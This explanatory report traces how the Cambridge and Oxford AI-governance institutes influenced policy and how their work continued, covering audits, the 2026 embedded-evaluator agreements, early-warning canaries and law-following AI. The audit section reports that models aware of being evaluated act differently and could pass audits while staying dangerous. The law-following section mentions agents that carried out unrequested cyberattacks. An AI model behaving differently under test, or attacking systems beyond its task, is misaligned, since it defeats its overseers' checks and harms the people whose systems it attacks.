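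The government broke up the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in January 2025. According to the unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), its work on algorithmic transparency went to the Government Digital Service, its work on AI assurance (checking that systems are trustworthy) went to a new AI Opportunities Unit, and its public attitudes researchers joined a digital inclusion team. All three teams were part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* reports that Andy Burnham's government scrapped the department on his first day as prime minister.

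Cave may still have shaped the CDEI as much as Govett thought. Some of the CDEI's functions outlived it, but the UK no longer has the separate advisory body that CFI argued for.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute

The Ada Lovelace Institute is an independent institute that studies the ethical and social effects of data and AI. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable funder, created it with £5 million over five years, after six months of consultation with other research organisations in 2017 and 2018. Cambridge can show more of the steps between CFI's research and its effect in this case.

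Tim Gardam, Nuffield's chief executive, wrote that contributions from CFI's director at a Royal Society seminar first shaped the foundation's approach. Nuffield then paid CFI for research to guide the new institute in its first months, and this research became the 2019 roadmap. Gardam wrote that CFI's conclusions "are now reflected in the Institute's mission statement and strategy".

Nuffield asked for research on a specific question, received it, and reported using it. Gardam had an interest in showing that Nuffield had spent its money well. The institute's public strategy for 2019–20 is weaker evidence than his statement, because Cambridge cites it for a partnership with CFI on comparing countries. His basic claim is still convincing, but it concerns an independent institute. Any effect on the law would depend on what the institute's staff then persuaded the government to do.

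### Singapore, the United Nations and the Vatican

Cambridge noted that governments and international bodies had announced more than 30 AI strategies in five years. It claimed that CFI had helped draft several of them, but none of the three examples it gave is a national AI strategy.

In Singapore, CFI held a series of events with the Centre for Strategic Futures, a unit in the prime minister's office. Cambridge says one of them, a 2018 workshop on AI risk, helped policymakers to navigate a new system of governance, and the prime minister's office supplied a statement supporting this. Cambridge also says the workshop "played a role" in Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework of 2019, but offers no separate evidence for that claim. The country's data protection regulator published the framework, so a statement from its staff would have been more useful.

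CFI's researchers also led the track on trust in AI, one of four at the UN's 2018 AI for Good summit, as the summit's web page confirms. Cambridge claims that CFI's research "set the agenda for discussion among all UN stakeholders in AI policy debate". That is far too strong a claim for one track out of four, and Cambridge names no UN decision that changed as a result.

In the Vatican example, members of a Vatican working group on robotics cited CFI's research in two footnotes to a 2020 comment piece for *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The piece discussed the event that launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The citations show that the group knew of CFI's work, but not that the work changed the Rome Call, which is a separate document.

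### The missing American and European evidence

In its summary, Cambridge also credits CFI with contributing to strategies published by the US government and the European Union, but the detailed section contains nothing about either. For the United States, Cambridge names no strategy, official or meeting that could be used to check the claim.

There is slightly more evidence of influence in Europe. Researchers from CSER and CFI responded to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on its AI white paper, one of the steps towards the EU's AI Act. But the Commission received more than 1,200 responses, and many asked for stricter rules on high-risk systems. Evidence that the Cambridge response mattered would be a proposal in it that few others made and that the Commission then adopted. Charlotte Stix could bring knowledge of EU policymaking to the project from her earlier job at the Commission,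 but that does not show that Cambridge's ideas influenced EU policy.

### OpenAI's Charter and other companies

Cambridge reports in the case study that CFI hosted a workshop on AI and security in Oxford in February 2018, with participants from Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI. It claims that this workshop and other contacts influenced the Charter OpenAI published that April, a short statement of the principles the company would follow in building AGI.

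Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had written their paper on race rhetoric in late 2017, so OpenAI's staff could have heard the argument from them before finishing the Charter. The concern that competitors will neglect safety also appears in both texts. In the Charter, OpenAI worried about "late-stage AGI development becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

OpenAI's promise about an AI race is quite different from Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice to present AI as a shared priority. OpenAI assumed that a real race could happen and promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The race paper's recommendations don't include such a promise.

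OpenAI could have found the general worry in several other places. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of FHI had modelled it in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which competing teams skimp on safety to finish first. The Future of Life Institute's Asilomar AI Principles, published in early 2017, also called on developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. OpenAI wrote that it had refined the Charter's strategy over two years, with feedback from many people inside and outside the company. Most of that period came before the Oxford workshop.

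The only evidence Cambridge lists that the work influenced OpenAI is the OpenAI Charter. Cambridge obtained statements from Samsung and from GoodAI, a smaller AI company, but none from OpenAI. Some influence is plausible, since the people involved knew one another and OpenAI staff had worked on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. But fear of an AI race was too common by 2018 to identify CFI as the source of the Charter's concern about racing.

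Talk of an AI race has also continued. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the chair opened a session on AI and work by describing the "frontier AI race" as a global competition to build and control the most advanced systems.

The remaining company claims are smaller. Digital Catapult, a government-backed agency that supports technology companies, launched an ethics framework for AI start-ups in September 2018, which Cambridge describes as partly influenced by CFI. The statements from GoodAI and Samsung concern the Animal-AI Olympics, a CFI competition that tested AI systems on problems adapted from research on animal intelligence. GoodAI's chief operating officer said the company had added the test environment to its research plans and expected it to drive progress in several kinds of machine learning. This is good evidence that CFI influenced GoodAI,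 but the company gained a better way to measure and improve its systems rather than a way to govern them responsibly.

### Bletchley and the existential-risk institutes

Cambridge submitted its case study before the British government made the dangers of advanced AI a priority. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the government launched what is now the AI Security Institute to test advanced models. The Lords committee had recommended a global summit on AI norms five years earlier. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes Britain as a global leader in coordinating work on AI safety, although the paper comes from GovAI, which has a stake in that work.

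The connection with CFI is easier to see in people's careers than in any official role for the centre. Jess Whittlestone, first author of the Nuffield roadmap, became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank concerned with extreme risks. CLTR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry* describes evidence she co-wrote for a Commons committee, which argued that Britain could lead the world in managing extreme risks from AI. She also thought the country might need more regulation that anticipated harm and applied across sectors. Cave and Beard appeared together before the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning. Parliament therefore heard from people CFI had trained or employed, but this does not show that the centre helped design the summit or the institute.

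Critics thought that people from this wider circle had too much power. In September 2023 Laurie Clarke of Politico reported on the influence that people linked to effective altruism, a movement in which many see AI as a threat to human survival, had in Sunak's government. Just before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, complained in an open letter that the government had sidelined the workers and communities most affected by AI. They shared the common worry that hypothetical catastrophes would distract ministers from present harms.

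Ministers could reply that they had consulted widely. In July 2023 a technology minister told the Lords that the government had heard from more than 300 people, including some from trade unions and civil society groups, at events about its AI white paper. It had also received over 400 written submissions, according to Parallel Parliament (2023). These figures don't show whose advice the government took, and being consulted on the white paper is different from being invited to help plan a summit.

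A better reply is that the institutes had argued their case for years with limited success. After the Lords report of 2018, The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* criticised the peers for paying too little attention to FHI's evidence on long-term safety. By mid-2023, ChatGPT had made AI's progress obvious to the public, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Ministers therefore had ample reason to worry even without urging from the Cambridge and Oxford institutes.

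The critics still have a point about the summit's agenda, which was much closer to the institutes' concerns than the Lords' conclusions had been. The institutes had spent years developing those concerns and training people who could explain them, so they were well placed when ministers became interested. But lists of officials' past employers and of CFI's meetings show only that people were connected, which is weak evidence of control or impact.

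### How to tell influence from participation

Dated drafts would be the most useful evidence. CFI's claim would be very strong if civil servants had drafted a remit for the CDEI that omitted AI governance, met Cave, and then added it with a note of his reasons. Records of advice that officials rejected would also help by showing whether CFI changed minds or mainly supplied arguments for decisions ministers had already made.

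An independent researcher could also ask the officials which outside advisers mattered most, without mentioning CFI first. Govett's testimony would be more convincing if her colleagues named Cave, and less so if they all named the Royal Society.

Unusual ideas are easier to trace than common ones. Many people wanted an AI commission in 2016, but Price proposed one with an explicit long-term focus, and the committee did not adopt that focus. If the four tensions in the work of Whittlestone and her colleagues appeared in a government's guidance in recognisable form, that would suggest influence. If a January 2018 draft of OpenAI's Charter already contained the passage about a competitive race, the February workshop was not its source.

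## What became of the project's work and its partner institutes?

CFI lists the project as complete, and no source names a formal successor. At Cambridge, the closest programme is AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), which CFI and CSER run jointly to study the risks and governance of advanced AI. At Oxford, the research that began at SAIRC grew into GovAI, which continued after the institute that first housed it closed.

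### AI:FAR and CFI's current position

AI:FAR's researchers study how AI could affect society in extreme or lasting ways, look for measures that would help across many possible futures, and work with governments and companies to put them into practice. Ó hÉigeartaigh directs the programme, according to *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy.

Some of the early work closely resembled CFI's plans for the project. AI:FAR's *Research themes* describes six months of small discussion groups and workshops on responsible innovation that Alexa Hagerty ran for people in industry. With support from Nesta, she also set up a project on how the public sees emotion recognition technology. Stilgoe and colleagues called this kind of public involvement "inclusion".

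AI:FAR's researchers used to write about AI in pandemics, defence and farming, but have since narrowed their focus to powerful general-purpose systems and the organisations that build them. AI:FAR's *Futures and foresight* gives some reasons for concern about these systems: the best models were quickly outgrowing the tests used to measure them, could work on longer tasks, and had begun to help with AI research itself. AI:FAR's focus is now closer to SAIRC's original worries than to CFI's broad opening agenda.

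In November 2023 Cambridge launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which brings together CFI, CSER and the newer Centre for Human-Inspired AI. The institute also offers degrees in subjects such as AI ethics and global risk, according to Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge*.

The Leverhulme Trust's £10 million grant was meant to last ten years, which ended in October 2026 if the grant began when CFI opened. In September 2026, the Institute for Technology and Humanity still listed CFI as one of its three centres, but the listing doesn't show who will fund CFI's research after the grant.

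### Checking what AI developers claim

One question for the project was how AI companies could build a "safety and benefits" culture. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has one, and in 2020 several AI:FAR researchers helped write a long report on this problem, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. Brundage, who had moved from FHI to OpenAI, and Avin led a group of nearly 60 authors that included Ó hÉigeartaigh and his Cambridge colleague Haydn Belfield.

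They argued that ethical principles would earn a company little trust unless other people could check whether it followed them. They therefore wanted developers to make verifiable claims, statements precise enough for others to test against evidence. They also asked how a developer could know whether its competitors were following good practice. In a trust dilemma, a reliable way to check on each other could let both sides be careful.

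The authors proposed ten mechanisms, in three groups:

- **Institutional:** Outside auditors examine a developer's claims, "red teams" attack a system to find its weaknesses, companies pay rewards to people who find bias or safety flaws, and developers share reports of incidents.
- **Software:** Audit trails record how developers built a system and what it did, interpretability research helps to explain its outputs, and privacy-preserving techniques let people work with sensitive data without exposing it.
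- **Hardware:** Secure chips help to show that a particular program ran unaltered, precise measurement of computing power makes claims about a project's size easier to check, and public funding for computing lets academics test what companies say.

Suppose a company says its model complies with dangerous requests no more than once in 1,000 attempts. A third-party auditor who makes 100 attempts and sees no failures has learned little, because even a model that fails once in 100 attempts would pass that test more than a third of the time.

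If the attempts are independent, a model that fails once in 1,000 has a 0.999ⁿ chance of getting through *n* attempts without a failure. That chance drops to 5% at about 3,000 attempts. The auditor therefore needs about 3,000 attempts with no failures to be 95% confident that the true rate is below the company's figure.

The auditor also has to choose the requests, since the company could pick ones it knows the model will refuse. Audit trails and secure hardware can help confirm that the auditor is testing the same model that customers use. It is harder to be sure that the model behaves normally during a test. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) cites Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour. A model that recognised the audit could pass all 3,000 attempts and still be dangerous in use, so a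 good auditor would also want to see training records and internal logs.

The 2020 paper did not settle who should conduct the audits. It considered an independent body with government-backed powers, audits within government, private expert organisations, and internal audits with some published results. It recommended a task force to work out how to conduct and fund audits. Funding matters because an auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason to be lenient.

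### The 2026 evaluator agreements

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors.

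These agreements resemble the private audits that Brundage, Avin and their co-authors discussed in their 2020 report, but there is no evidence that the report led to them. Anthropic instead cites Amodei's September essay and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

The evaluators' terms vary a good deal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes METR's terms at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's terms at OpenAI, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms there.

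| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls within them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
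| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations | OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on models used only inside the company |

All three evaluators write their own conclusions, but the companies control much of the evidence readers would need to check those conclusions. For example, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers move faster.

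For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which sounds much broader than the predefined categories in its October arrangement. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but must trust METR's judgement of it.

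Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's authority, because METR is there only with Anthropic's agreement and lacks the legal powers that bank examiners have.

Transluce takes no payment for its work at OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish its requests and say which ones OpenAI refused. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious restriction, since a company may use its most capable systems internally before it releases them. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company will see them even if the public does not.

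Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Transluce's announcement supports this, describing its access as not comparable to "employee-like" access. Apollo's staff also cannot publish what they learn from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

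Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, adds that access alone doesn't make an evaluation credible. In the remarks EconoTimes reports, she said that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent. The 2020 paper called for a task force to answer much the same questions.

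### Canaries for AI progress

Audits mostly concern systems that already exist. In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a way to get earlier warning of large changes. The title refers to the canaries that coal miners took underground to warn them of poisonous air. An earlier paper on the idea won the best paper award at a workshop, although AI:FAR notes that Ó hÉigeartaigh was one of the workshop's organisers.

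The method starts with an event that people want to be warned about, such as harmful uses of language models or AI that matches a very broad range of human abilities. Researchers ask experts which capabilities AI would need first. The experts then together map these capabilities as milestones, drawing an arrow from one to another wherever progress on the first would help bring about the second. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a good candidate for a canary, because reaching it could lead to progress in several areas.

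One of Cremer and Whittlestone's examples is flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it. They thought this could help AI keep learning, cope with changing data, and revise old interpretations in light of new information. A regulator that could monitor only a few capabilities would therefore learn more by watching memory than by watching a skill that doesn't lead to other capabilities.

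Canaries are a practical response to Collingridge's dilemma because they give people something specific to look for while the technology is still fairly easy to change. Cremer and Whittlestone wanted to use the extra time for public participation in decisions about AI, so that the experts who drew the map would not also decide how to respond.

The maps are still hypotheses, and a different group of experts might draw different ones. AI could also reach the same result by a route not on the maps, in which case the canary would give no warning. The maps show which developments lead to others, but not when any of them will happen.

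It can also be hard to tell when AI has reached a milestone. If an AI agent writes notes to itself and reads them the next day, it gets some of the benefits of flexible memory without learning in the way the experts may have meant. Setting a precise test in advance would reduce this problem, but many such tests have quickly become too easy for models.

A canary, or early warning sign, is also of limited use if only the company can see it. On almost any map of AI milestones, AI that speeds up AI research would lead to many others, because faster research could bring most of them closer. METR looked for this at Anthropic, but the public received its conclusions without most of the best evidence.

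### Cooperation with China

Early warning would do more good if rival countries could agree on how to respond. In 2019 Cambridge researchers and Chinese colleagues set up the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance. In 2020 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Whittlestone wrote *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* with Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two others.

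The paper argued that people often underestimate how much misunderstandings, relative to fundamental disagreements, undermine trust between East Asia and the West. Countries don't need to agree about every use of AI to cooperate on some of them, and they can sometimes agree on a practical rule while disagreeing about the values behind it. Two governments could, for example, share reports of AI accidents even if they held very different views on free speech. The paper recommended translating important documents, exchanging researchers, and planning research together.

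This approach is most promising where both sides would benefit from the same precaution. It is less promising where they understand each other well but want different things, as they may over military uses of AI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has continued this work as co-chair of the International AI Governance Programme at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to CSaP. The role lets him present the case against an AI race, which he made in his 2025 paper, directly to people in China. But the Chinese government backs the conference and can use it to promote its own policies, and his role is not evidence that either side has changed course.

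### Law-following AI

CFI has also helped convene two workshops on law-following AI with the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* describes the first, which brought more than 40 scholars to Cambridge in August 2025. CFI co-hosted the second at Jesus College, Cambridge, from 10 to 12 June 2026, and the organisers planned for about 100 people.

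A law-following AI agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. If a user asked it to find out why a competitor's product was selling well, it could read reviews and public accounts, but it would not break into the competitor's email. The rule against illegal means would cover the OpenAI agents that carried out cyberattacks nobody had requested.

Existing law is a useful starting point for deciding how AI agents should behave because it is more specific than most lists of ethical principles and, in a democracy, the public has some say over it. But laws differ between countries, some are unjust, and lawyers often disagree about what a law requires until a court decides. The Institute for Law & AI put several of these difficulties to participants in its *Workshop on Law-Following AI 2026*: which laws agents should follow, how strictly, how they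 should judge whether an action is likely to be illegal, and when governments should require them to obey.

The workshops also show that Cambridge's link with Oxford's former researchers has outlasted SAIRC. LawAI's Cullen O'Keefe, listed first on *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), earlier led FHI's paper on the windfall clause, a proposal for AI companies to promise in advance to share any enormous profits. He also co-wrote *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), where he lists GovAI as a second affiliation.

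### From SAIRC to GovAI

GovAI began at Oxford as the Governance of AI Program, the main research programme to come out of SAIRC. Bostrom directed it with the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Kumar reports that Dafoe divided its research into three areas: where the technology might go, how companies and governments would compete or cooperate over it, and what good governance of advanced AI would look like.

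The programme's projects soon became more specific than SAIRC's founding summary had suggested. In March 2018 its researchers published *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a study of the country's national strategy. They also examined how private companies would deal with governments and where the world's AI talent and hardware were located. Jade Leung, who worked on relations between firms and governments, later became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute.

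GovAI left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit. By then the university had frozen FHI's hiring and fundraising. Independence freed GovAI from those restrictions and allowed it to continue after FHI closed.

### Why FHI closed

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, after 19 years. In its final statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. It said the faculty had imposed the freeze in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

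The university gave less detail. In a statement quoted in Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, it said that it regularly considers how best to organise its research and had closed FHI as a result. It also acknowledged FHI's important contribution and said that researchers elsewhere in Oxford were likely to continue the work. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of capacity to manage the institute.

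Ough found evidence of failings on both sides. Staff needed 308 emails to get one small grant paid into FHI's account. During the pandemic, a donor offered money to expand an FHI project that forecast the spread of COVID-19, but it never expanded because accepting the grant through the university proved too difficult.

However, Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at FHI, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned in 2021, he made a similar complaint to Bostrom, saying that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The faculty also wanted papers in prestigious philosophy journals, while FHI wanted ideas that could change the world and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

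In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, then told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. Bostrom says the university told him the email had nothing to do with FHI's closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him. The hiring freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email cannot have started FHI's decline, though it may have made the institute harder to save.

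### The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative

Research on AI governance has continued at the Oxford Martin School, a part of the university that supports work on global problems. Toby Ord, who wrote SAIRC's early paper on the atomic bomb, moved there after FHI closed. The school also hosts the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

In March 2025 Open Philanthropy, which had helped to pay for SAIRC ten years earlier, recommended a grant of about £4.25 million ($5.4 million) over four years for the initiative. According to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*, the money will pay for a new programme in technical AI governance that supports postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics. In pounds, the grant is about four times the size of the whole SAIRC award, which Oxford shared with Cambridge.
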